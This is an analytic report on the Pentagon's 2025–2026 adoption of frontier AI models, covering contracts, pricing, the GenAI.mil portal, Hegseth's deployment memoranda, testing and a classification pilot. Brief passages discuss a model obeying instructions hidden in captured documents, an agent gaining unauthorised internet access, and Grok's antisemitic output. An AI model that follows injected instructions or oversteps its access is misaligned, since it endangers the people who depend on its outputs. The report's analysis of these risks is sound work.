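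The reply that unreliable systems lose wars works best for failures that are frequent and easy to see. Pilots notice when missiles miss, but there is no such warning of an instruction hidden in a captured document, or of a recommendation that is sound in every exercise and wrong in the first week of a war. According to the Republic of Agora's paper, militaries often learn such lessons from the adversary in wartime. The reply is therefore a reason to test systems before widening their access, but it doesn't guarantee that competition will make officials do so.

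### What is known about the Chinese military

Chinese doctrine resembles the American argument. China's 2019 defence white paper states that intelligent warfare is on the horizon, and Chinese military writers use the word "intelligentized" for forces that rely on AI to gather information, decide and act. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has sought to use AI to make decisions faster and act before its adversaries can. These sources are good evidence of the PLA's aims but do not establish its current capabilities.

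*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, analysed 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were prominent among the winners, alongside many younger firms that reported no state ownership. As in the United States, the military was buying from a commercial industry that had developed mostly outside it.

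Later PLA tenders mention DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had seen a dozen such tenders from that year, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had presented a military vehicle that it said could use DeepSeek to drive itself on combat-support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that they said would take human planners 48 hours. Norinco and the researchers were describing their own work, and nobody outside has checked whether the 10,000 assessments were any good.

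A senior US official had gone further in June 2025, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. The official cited more than 150 mentions of the company in the procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry around it. Reuters could not verify the count. Even a correct count would not show that DeepSeek helped willingly, because the company publishes its models for anyone to download, and a PLA unit can run one without the company's help or knowledge. The official may have had secret intelligence about the company's conduct, but outsiders cannot assess it.

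Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model into a tool for military intelligence, although Meta's licence prohibited military use. A company that publishes a model has even less control over it than Anthropic has over a copy of Claude on a classified network, because it cannot decide who receives the model.

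A tender records what a unit asked for, and an award notice records what it agreed to buy. Neither normally shows whether the system works, which secret files it may read, or whether a commander sees its answer as a summary or as a draft order. These records also end in 2025, a long time ago in AI development. They give American officials enough reason to plan for a PLA that uses language models widely, but they don't show that the PLA has given its models wider access than the Pentagon has. An argument for speed based on catching up depends on the PLA being ahead in this way.

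### Where the US–China talks stand

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that rivals could reduce the danger by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims. The United States and China have made a modest start on building trust. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), officials held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) set out what the two presidents had agreed by the end of that month's state visit. The American and Chinese texts, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, though the American text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". Both create a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange due in November.

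Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger for using the channel would be an autonomous agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. A working channel could keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it would not slow the AI race.

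On 10 or 11 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary and lead American official on relations with China, said the two countries were still establishing the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report on his speech by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first statement covers every military decision, while the second covers only major actions. Neither defines human involvement, so an officer who signs a machine-drafted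 order without reading it might satisfy both.

VOA found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks, although the two countries had put their earlier commitment on human control of nuclear weapons in writing. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi only as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Checking compliance would be hard in any case, because a foreign government cannot see whether a person reviewed an order on a classified network.

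The two countries kept competing in the meantime. Frudd reports that in the same CNBC interview, Bessent called the race and the agreement "two very different" matters and insisted that the United States must stay ahead. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Commerce Department had that week restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips, under a rule that Bessent's department helped write.

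In early December Sky News Arabia (2026) reported that Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than a month before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The AI dialogue began as part of the trade consultations, so it may end if the truce collapses.

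## 2025: What AI companies gain from defence work

Companies could also publicly justify working with the US military by arguing that the United States has to stay ahead in AI. Google made a version of this argument in February 2025, when it dropped the pledges it had published after the Maven protests. Its blog post on the change, *Responsible AI*, cites "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and urges companies and governments that value freedom and equality to build AI together, partly to support national security.

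The new principles replaced the list of forbidden work with three general aims, including "bold innovation" and responsible development. An employee who objects to a project can no longer point to the list and has to argue that the project is irresponsible.

Google made this change before there was much money in the work. The previous November, Fortune (2024) reported that the military's generative AI work seemed to be mostly small projects and tests, many of them on routine office tasks, though the relationship could become huge.

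### The July 2025 agreements

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office, the CDAO, announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each contract has a ceiling of $200 million (CDAO, 2025), which is the most the department may spend, not a sum it has promised to pay. The contracts run for two years, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025).

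The companies were to help develop workflows for AI agents, a step beyond the tech-support and file-finding tools the armed services already used. The department didn't say which missions it had in mind (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). But the models were to run on existing platforms, including the Maven Smart System and Advana, the department's data-analysis platform, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*. So the plan already included access to military data and a command system before the companies had built the prototypes.

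xAI was the most surprising choice. After an update, its chatbot Grok had produced racist and antisemitic comments and in one instance called itself "MechaHitler". Trump had also fallen out with Musk that summer and threatened to cancel his companies' government contracts. The department can test a separate version of a model before using it, so Grok's public behaviour did not prove it unfit for military work. Still, the department seems to have cared more about having several suppliers than about any one supplier's recent record.

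### What the companies agreed to do

The public announcements gave little detail about what either side would do. The Intercept sued for the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. According to its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The work could cover intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

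Under the contracts, the department may also give the companies test data based on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies brief officials on how their models perform, comment on the department's AI strategies and join tabletop exercises, in which staff work through an imagined situation. Google also agreed to report on how adversaries use AI.

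This exchange may be worth more to a supplier than the fee. A company that knows which tasks the military tests and what it plans to buy can prepare its next model accordingly. The company can also comment on the strategy that will determine how much AI the department buys.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of their own future models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. In her view, such forecasts have so far offered little evidence and have emphasised dangers that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. The department has good reason to ask for them, because outsiders know very little about unreleased models. But a supplier that warns of an arms race also makes a case for its own product, so officials need someone independent to check the forecast.

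The Intercept found that later versions of the contracts added work, but the government had blacked out the details. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to help military staff install and use its system, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations. Engineers working there can see failures in the model that a supplier outside the network would miss, and they can suggest more uses for it. A headquarters that relies on OpenAI's staff will also find it harder to change supplier.

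Two documents indicate that the department asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refused military requests. The department and OpenAI both told The Intercept, which is suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case, that the government had released these drafts by mistake and that the final contract contained no such provision. The February amendment has a "System Oversight" section, which the government redacted in full. The Intercept found no such section in the papers from Google and xAI, but it could not make a fair comparison because it was still waiting for their classified-network contracts.

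Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in military conflict, said the contracts cast some doubt on the limits AI companies say they have placed on military use. OpenAI replied that its signed agreement forbids mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The contracts are good evidence that the two sides work together more closely than the companies' announcements suggested. But so much of the text is blacked out that the contracts don't show what the engineers built or whether anyone broke a limit.

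### How little the contracts pay

A $200 million ceiling over two years comes to at most $100 million a year. The table compares that figure with Anthropic's revenue at different times. The run rates, which project recent revenue over a full year, come from Harris and Cho, and the 2025 revenue comes from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The last row uses third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which thezvi reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

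| Measure of Anthropic's revenue | Dollars a year | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025, doubled | 2.3 billion | 4.3% |
| Full year 2025 | 4.6 billion | 2.2% |
| Run rate, February 2026 | 14 billion | 0.7% |
| Run rate, May 2026 | 47 billion | 0.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026, times four | 67 billion | 0.15% |

The contract mattered more to Anthropic at signing than a year later. In July 2025 it could have added about 4% to the company's revenue, although the full $100 million would have covered just over 1% of that year's operating loss. By May 2026 Anthropic was taking in more than $100 million a day.

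These shares are upper limits, since the department need not spend up to the ceiling. Anthropic said in the prospectus for its planned share sale that all its contracts with government agencies brought in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The July contract was small for OpenAI too. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from capefearadvisors, gives a second-hand figure of $13.07 billion for OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and $100 million is about 0.8% of that.

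Palantir, which built the Maven Smart System, depends on the government far more. Palantir (2026) reported $953 million in revenue from the US government for the third quarter of 2026, about 41% of its total of $2.313 billion. That quarter's government revenue was nearly five times the two-year ceiling of a July contract. A year earlier, Palantir's US government revenue was $486 million, according to Constellation Research's *Palantir US commercial revenue jumps 121% in Q3, ups outlook*. Its sales to American companies have grown faster since then, but the government's share of the total was also about 41% a year earlier, judging by the growth rates Palantir gives.

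Palantir's figure includes civilian agencies, so the company would lose less than that by falling out with the Pentagon alone. Even so, it can hardly afford the revenue it would risk by refusing an important military use of its software. Anthropic could lose its whole Pentagon contract with little effect on its finances, so the Pentagon cannot put much pressure on it just by threatening to cancel.

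### Models for a dollar or less

A few weeks after the July agreements, the same companies began selling their models to federal agencies for almost nothing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates prices for the whole government, announced ChatGPT at $1 per agency in August (GSA, 2025) and Claude for $1 within a week. In September it added Grok at $0.42 per organisation, with xAI engineers to help agencies install it.

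| Supplier | First price | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until the end of 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off usage from 27 October 2026 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | First offer set to end on 15 November 2026 |
| xAI | $0.42 per organisation | First offer runs to March 2027 |

A purchase guide from the reseller Carahsoft lists Anthropic's price as $1 per organisation, though later news reports give it as $1 per user. According to the guide, the offer covers only the base versions of two Anthropic models, Haiku and Sonnet, and is limited to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. It was therefore not a discount for the military, but it gave Anthropic a way to sell to the rest of the government while its Pentagon work was growing.

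A supplier that charges an agency a dollar is giving up revenue to get staff used to its product. Staff learn how to phrase requests, save their best prompts and build routines around the answers. By the time the price rises, the agency may find it easier to pay than to start again. OpenAI's price rose in September 2026, when it began charging for use, at half its normal rate, under an agreement announced by GSA. Anthropic extended its dollar offer by a month, to the end of October, as FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* reported. It then agreed to a 40% discount for federal, state, local, tribal and territorial governments. By then agencies were contending with a "dependency on promotional pricing", according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Paying by use could also make their bills hard to predict,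 because a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

Anthropic estimated that the new agreement could save the government $1 billion, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. If all of those savings come from the 40% discount, public bodies would pay $1.5 billion for usage that would normally cost $2.5 billion. That is more than seven times the ceiling of Anthropic's Pentagon contract. The estimate has no stated time period, and Anthropic has every reason to make its discount sound large. But the estimate suggests that Anthropic expects government, now a tiny market, to become a serious one.

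Anthropic also claims that about 500 government organisations use Claude and that weekly users of its government version have increased about eightfold since February 2026. Business Today notes that nobody has independently verified these figures. If they are right, Claude spread quickly through the rest of the government while the Pentagon was trying to remove it. Usage at a price of one dollar is weak evidence of value, though, because no official had to decide whether the model was worth its full price.

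### GenAI.mil and the cost of switching

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a web portal meant to give more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. Google's Gemini was the first, and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that ChatGPT was added after months of security testing. The dispute over Anthropic's usage limits kept Claude out.

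The department approved all three models for unclassified work at Impact Level 5. The military version of ChatGPT is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. GenAI.mil therefore widened access mainly by letting more people put military documents into a frontier model. With so many users, the department is also less likely to notice when individually harmless records together reveal a secret.

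Google was the portal's only supplier for more than eight months, long enough for many staff to get used to Gemini. OpenAI's version lets users build custom chatbots for recurring tasks, such as filling in travel forms. If a headquarters built 50 of these and each took a day to rebuild and check on another model, changing supplier would take 50 working days, even if the new model was free. The department has published no such figure, and many of the tools might be simple enough to move in an hour.

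An official told Vincent that the department wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock". A portal with three suppliers helps because staff can try the same task on each model, and they will still have a chatbot if the department drops one supplier. The portal does less to reduce dependence on the links between a model and the department's own software. Such links had already helped Palantir keep rivals out of Maven, and the July agreements let AI companies build their own.

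### Approvals, contractors and investors

Permission to work with secret material gives a company an advantage that rivals can't quickly copy. Anthropic gained this advantage partly through Palantir, which already had approval for classified operations, according to *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In early March 2026 Google, OpenAI and xAI belonged to the same $200 million programme as Anthropic, but their models weren't yet in use on classified systems. Anthropic had lost this advantage by 1 May. DW reported that the Pentagon had by then signed agreements for its classified networks with a group of companies that included OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

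Approval also does little for a company if the customer won't buy. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic said in October 2026 that some Claude models on Amazon's cloud still had authorization for Impact Levels 4 and 5. But by then the Pentagon was free to enforce its order to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

Sales to defence contractors may matter more than the Pentagon's own purchases. After Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors in February 2026 to stop doing business with Anthropic, some stopped using Claude and others waited, Harris and Cho write. Amazon and Google also do business with the military. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales, about $2.16 billion, through their cloud services, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). If the order had forced those two companies to drop Claude,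 Anthropic would have lost a sales channel worth more than 20 times the yearly maximum of its Pentagon contract. A court later blocked the order, but other suppliers could see how much a dispute with the Pentagon might cost them in sales to other customers.

Anthropic's experience is evidence against the idea that government work protects a company from hostile officials. The company had a Pentagon contract, models on classified networks and a $1 offer to civilian agencies, but the administration still acted against it twice in 2026. The second time, in June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company disabled both for every customer until the department lifted the restrictions later that month. GSA removed Anthropic from its purchasing lists in the spring, but restored it after a court ruling and signed the wider agreement in October.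 Any protection seems to come from particular agencies that want the product, and it didn't extend to the Pentagon once it and Anthropic disagreed about terms.

Investors notice such disputes. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), published four days after the export restrictions began, identified the problem as the government's power to shut the company down. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that official attitudes could affect its customers, partners and investors, and names the losses it may suffer from its exclusion. Companies routinely list political risks when they sell shares, and Mint notes that SpaceX also warned about its government relationships, so the warning does little to show how likely the damage is. But Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion, so a 1% fall would cost its shareholders $20 billion, a hundred times the ceiling of the July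 contract.

### The companies' reasons and the pressure against them

The companies talk mostly about public service and national advantage. According to Washington Technology's *GSA and Anthropic ink deal for Claude AI across all government branches* (2025), when Anthropic made its dollar offer, its chief executive Dario Amodei said American leadership in AI required government institutions to have "the most capable, secure AI tools available". Anthropic has also argued its safety testing and strict usage policies make Claude especially suitable for national security work. OpenAI told The Intercept that its tools support "legitimate national security work", including cyber defence.

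These reasons may be sincere, but they usually favour the same decisions as the commercial ones, so it is rarely possible to tell from a company's conduct which mattered more. Anthropic's refusal to give up its usage limits in February 2026 is a partial exception, because it put the contract and much else at risk, although it also won the company customers. Harris and Cho report that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using it, while users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon.

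People who install an app in protest may never pay for it, so a higher app ranking may not bring in revenue. But the contract was so small that even a modest rise in subscription revenue could be worth more. Anthropic earned $789 million from subscriptions in 2025, so a 13% increase would have matched the most the Pentagon could pay it in a year.

Employees seem to have had less influence than users. Daily AI Bites, an unsigned website, describes a 2026 letter in which many Google employees urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, not to deepen the company's military AI work. The site says the BBC saw the letter, but its account is weak evidence on its own. If it is accurate, the protest did not stop Google from joining the classified-network agreements days later. In 2018 a staff protest was enough to end Google's work on Maven. By 2026 the company was supplying a portal built for 3 million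 people, and it no longer had a published promise to stay out of weapons work that employees could hold it to.

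## January 2026: the Pentagon orders barriers to AI removed

By the end of 2025 the Pentagon had contracts with four suppliers of frontier models and a portal meant for more than 3 million people. Many of the remaining limits on access came from the department's own staff. Data owners could refuse to share their records, and authorizing officials could take months to approve a system. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out to change this in a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The Defense Department had used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.

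Hegseth named seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including GenAI.mil and a project on agents for battle management. The first users of each project had to demonstrate it to the department's leaders within six months. He also gave the whole department general rules with short deadlines.

| Order | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Every part of the department delivers a catalogue of its data to the CDAO | 30 days, to 8 February |
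| The intelligence under secretary arranges similar access to intelligence data | 30 days, to 8 February |
| An office that refuses a CDAO data request justifies the refusal | 7 days |
| A "Barrier Removal Board" waives rules that slow AI down | Monthly |
| New models reach military users | 30 days from public release |
| Contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language | 180 days, to 8 July |

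A catalogue lists what data an office holds, which systems hold them and how to get access. An office with a catalogue can no longer avoid requests by keeping quiet about its records, though the catalogue itself doesn't release any data. The department had already ordered such catalogues in May 2021, and Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* described central access to data as a four-year-old goal. Hegseth added a way to enforce that goal by letting the CDAO order the release of any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose, as long as it follows security guidelines.

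Hegseth asked for "parallel treatment" and "exploitation pathways" for intelligence data, but defined neither term. An intelligence report can reveal the person or listening device it came from, so the people who collected it have stronger reasons to limit who reads it than a supply office has for its own records. Parallel treatment is safe only if the new pathways keep those limits.

Hegseth's department issued two more memoranda the same day. One turned part of the Advana data platform into a "War Data Platform" that would give AI agents and other software standardized access to data. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists milestones running to early October and warns that the changes will expose contractors' own systems more directly to the department's demands for data and logs.

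### The case for speed

Hegseth explained his reasons three days later in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. "Data hoarding is now a national security risk", he said, according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He wanted the department to treat obstacles to data sharing, approval, testing and contracting as risks to operations, not just inconveniences.

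Delays in approving AI systems can lead to deaths that are easy to overlook. If a faulty system sends a convoy down a mined road, an investigation will probably find the fault. But perhaps nobody will connect the deaths to the delay if a sound system that could have warned the convoy had not yet been approved. Officials who are held responsible only for faulty systems will therefore tend to approve systems too slowly.

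This argument assumes that the system would have worked and that the approval process kept it from the convoy. A member of the Maven team made the same two assumptions when he blamed Google for the deaths in Kabul. Hegseth's memorandum contains no example of a death that faster approval would have prevented, and the gains officials have reported come mostly from staff work. The department told Congress in May 2026 that nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). The same work traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. That is a large saving if the order was as good as one produced the usual way, but the figures don't show whether it was.

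Hegseth also asked the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. No model is perfectly aligned, so on the mildest reading he was only telling officials not to wait for one that is. But he applied this comparison to every system, from a tool that fills in forms to an agent that helps manage a battle. He is probably right about the form-filling tool, but whether he is right about the agent depends on how often it misbehaves and how much damage it can do before someone stops it. Testers need time to measure both.

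### What happens when a data owner refuses

Suppose a team wants to build the readiness tool described earlier, which combines maintenance, supply and deployment records. A planning office holds the deployment plans and doesn't want to share them. Without the new rules, the team would have to persuade the office, which could refuse, ask for another briefing or simply not reply. Under the memorandum the dispute might go like this, with invented dates:

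1. On 2 March the team finds the plans in the catalogue and gets the CDAO to request them. The seven-day rule covers only the CDAO's requests, so the team needs its support.
2. On 4 March the planning office refuses, because the combined records could reveal which battalions will be unready and when.
3. By 11 March the office must justify its refusal to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Hegseth did not specify when the seven days begin, so the office might have only until 9 March.
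4. Michael must then "remediate or escalate". He can settle the matter himself or send it to Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, and the memorandum gives neither of them a deadline.
5. If the office relied on one of the department's own rules, the Barrier Removal Board could waive that rule at its next monthly meeting. If it relied on a statute, the board could not.

The burden of proof has moved from the team to the planning office. The team needs only cleared users and a valid purpose, and the office has to show why that isn't enough. If the office does nothing, it breaks an order. It can agree without any paperwork, but to refuse it must write to one of the most senior officials in the department.

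The planning office has to defend its caution to Michael, who is hardly neutral because he is also responsible for the speed of AI deployment. The third January memorandum made him the department's sole chief technology officer, at the head of a group of innovation organisations that includes the CDAO. He also receives monthly reports on how fast the seven projects deploy AI.

There is still a good argument for the change. A data owner may take the blame for a leak but gets little credit when another office makes good use of its records, so it has reason to refuse too often. Making refusal harder can correct for that. But some sound objections are difficult to prove in a week. The planning office's records may be harmless on their own and reveal a secret only when someone combines them with records the office has never seen. Michael could perhaps release the month of each deployment and withhold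 the exact date, which would keep much of the tool's value, but he would need staff who understand the risk well enough to suggest it.

### What testing fits into 30 days

Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were "months or years old". He made delivery within 30 days of public release a main criterion for buying models, so slower suppliers may lose business. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy engineering officer, reports that the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer to grant an authorization to operate. In the Army, approval for an office network doesn't cover use in the field, which needs a separate assessment.

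Thirty days is enough to find common faults. If a model fails on a fraction p of tasks, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting n tasks in a row right. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 correct answers in a row. Checking them at 10 minutes each takes 500 hours, which three people could do in the 21 or so working days of a month. For a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the department would need about 30,000 correct answers in a row and 30 people to check them in the same time.

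The acceptable failure rate depends on the task and the number of users. GenAI.mil had about 1.7 million users by the summer of 2026. If each asked one question a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 1,700 bad answers daily. The department could probably tolerate that for travel forms, but not for warnings of incoming missiles.

The calculation also assumes that the test questions resemble the real work. The department's testing manual requires test data independent of the supplier's training data, Courtney notes, and the services label their data differently. A Navy team that wants to check an Army model on Navy records may have to spend part of the month reformatting them. One service also doesn't have to accept another's results, even when both use a model for nearly the same job.

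Testing a model with random questions reveals little about how it will handle deliberate attacks, because an attacker searches for questions that make it fail. Courtney quotes the National Institute of Standards and Technology's admission that attacks on AI are currently more numerous and powerful than the available defences. He also found that the testing manual does not require testers to attack a model before approving it. A model could therefore pass every operational test and still obey an instruction hidden in a captured document.

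The department has ways to make time for more testing. A supplier could hand over a model before its public release, so that testing starts earlier. The department could approve a platform such as GenAI.mil once and then check only what a new model changes. Courtney proposes matching the time to the risk: 72 hours of automated checks for chatbots and document summaries, 15 days when one service adopts a logistics or intelligence tool that another has certified, and the full process for targeting and weapons. This seems much more sensible than a single 30-day target for everything.

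Slow replacement also leaves known weaknesses in place on classified networks. That is a good reason to replace an approved model quickly with a better version for the same job, but a weaker reason to rush a model into a job that no model has done before.

### The duties that Congress imposed

The Barrier Removal Board may waive only "non-statutory requirements". Three weeks before the memorandum, Trump had signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the yearly law that sets defence policy. By Courtney's account, the act requires the department to:

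- write a policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI within 180 days, covering threats such as data leaks, tampering and hidden instructions (section 1512);
- create a security framework for AI that also covers physical security and insiders, as an extension of its existing cybersecurity rules (section 1513);
- add AI to its mandatory cybersecurity training within a year (section 1515);
- set up a team to assess AI models by June 2026, which must produce standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use by June 2027 (section 1533);
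- provide "sandboxes", closed environments for trying out AI (section 1534), and form a steering committee on future AI (section 1535).

No board can cancel these duties, but they mostly require the department to write rules and set up bodies. In Courtney's summary, none of them bars a particular model from use until it passes a particular test. If the department writes such a test into its own policy, the board might treat the test as non-statutory and waive it for one system while leaving the policy in force. Lawyers could dispute that reading, but under it Congress would have much less control than the list suggests.

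The schedule also favours speed. The seven projects were due to show results by July 2026, almost a year before the testing standards were due. Courtney concludes that the standards will come too late for the projects.

The board also cannot waive statutes on surveillance or procurement. It presumably cannot set aside Obama's order on classification either, because a defence secretary cannot give it more power than he has.

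### What the department had done by late 2026

Several deadlines slipped. Hegseth promised in January that Grok would join GenAI.mil "later this month", but it arrived on 31 August. In mid-June OpenAI still expected its own model to follow in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*), but it went live on the same day as Grok. An official told Vincent that day, "We are moving at wartime speed". Preparing a model for the portal involves security testing by DISA and the National Security Agency, a former defence official told Military Times.

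These delays affected each company's first product on the portal, and later versions may pass more quickly. But the delays suggest that the security agencies' checks took priority over the timetable, even though the defence secretary was pushing for speed.

The data catalogues are also incomplete in at least one large organisation. Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the Air Force's equipment, adopted a plan dated 1 September that allows about six months to catalogue its data and AI projects, Executive Gov reports. The command may have sent a partial list by February, since Hegseth had asked for "current" catalogues. The plan also requires the command to meet each phase's criteria before starting the next, and the command's strategy keeps the department's 2021 guidance on responsible AI. Some of the older caution has therefore survived in the organisations that must carry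 out Hegseth's orders.

Restrictions on GenAI.mil were still in place in the autumn. The Navy ordered its staff to move to the portal by 30 April but prohibited them from entering personally identifiable or health information. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who complained that the portal could not support agents or reach an email inbox. The official claimed that work taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. This is one person's estimate, and the home computer presumably held no controlled data. The complaint does explain why users, as well as Hegseth, are pressing to connect the portal to more systems.

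Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, gave a more positive account on 30 June, saying that GenAI.mil had more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Both accounts could be true if most of these "agents" are chatbots that have saved instructions but cannot act on other systems.

The department was also trying to use AI to speed up approvals. Edwards describes a pilot in which AI agents do some of the compliance work for an authorization to operate. Stanley's view is that people should not have to type out "massive pages of documents every time". *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the new procedures took effect on 8 September. Drafting forms is a good use of a language model, but it becomes risky if the official who must judge a system's remaining dangers sees only a file written by another model and has no time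 to examine the system.

Oversight of responsible use was much weaker. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the office responsible for it had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). A blog's account of the same audit, Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026), adds that nearly half the plan for responsible AI was unfinished and that the main coordinating council had gone months without meeting. Hegseth's memorandum was at most seven weeks old in February, so it probably didn't cause most of the staff shortage, but he was speeding up deployment while the office that should have checked it was mostly unstaffed.

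### A pilot to classify information with AI

On 5 October Feinberg ordered a trial of AI in classifying information. The department has until early April 2027 to begin a small deployment of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that, if the trial succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all the department's original classification decisions.

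The phrase could mean that ACME would keep a searchable record of officials' decisions, so that two offices don't mark the same fact differently. It could also mean that ACME would propose the decisions and officials would approve them. Obama's order would still require a person with the authority to classify to sign, but that signature could become routine if there were enough documents to get through.

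Feinberg's reasons are strong. He wrote that the current procedures lead to incorrect classifications and trap vital data in separate systems. An Air Force notice in August described hundreds of classifying officials who work with outdated tools and make frequent errors, and a backlog of roughly 140 million paper pages. At one minute a page, 1,000 people each working 2,000 hours a year would need more than a year just to read them.

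Josh Wallin of CNAS told DefenseScoop that officials are right to worry about over-classification, which can keep information from allies who need it. He also warned that AI could misclassify material faster than people do, and that an adversary might obtain a wrongly released document through an ally with weaker security. If ACME marked one page in 1,000 too low, the backlog alone would contain 140,000 under-classified pages. A fair test would compare ACME's error rate with that of human reviewers. It would also count over-classification and under-classification separately, because the department can release an over-classified page later but can't recall one that an adversary has copied.

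Wallin added that the problem of combined records could grow faster as more documents lose their protection. ACME might help, since software can compare a new document with far more old ones than any official could remember. The pilot would have to test this directly, and Wallin questioned its apparently short length. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models it would use.

### Plans to train models on secret data

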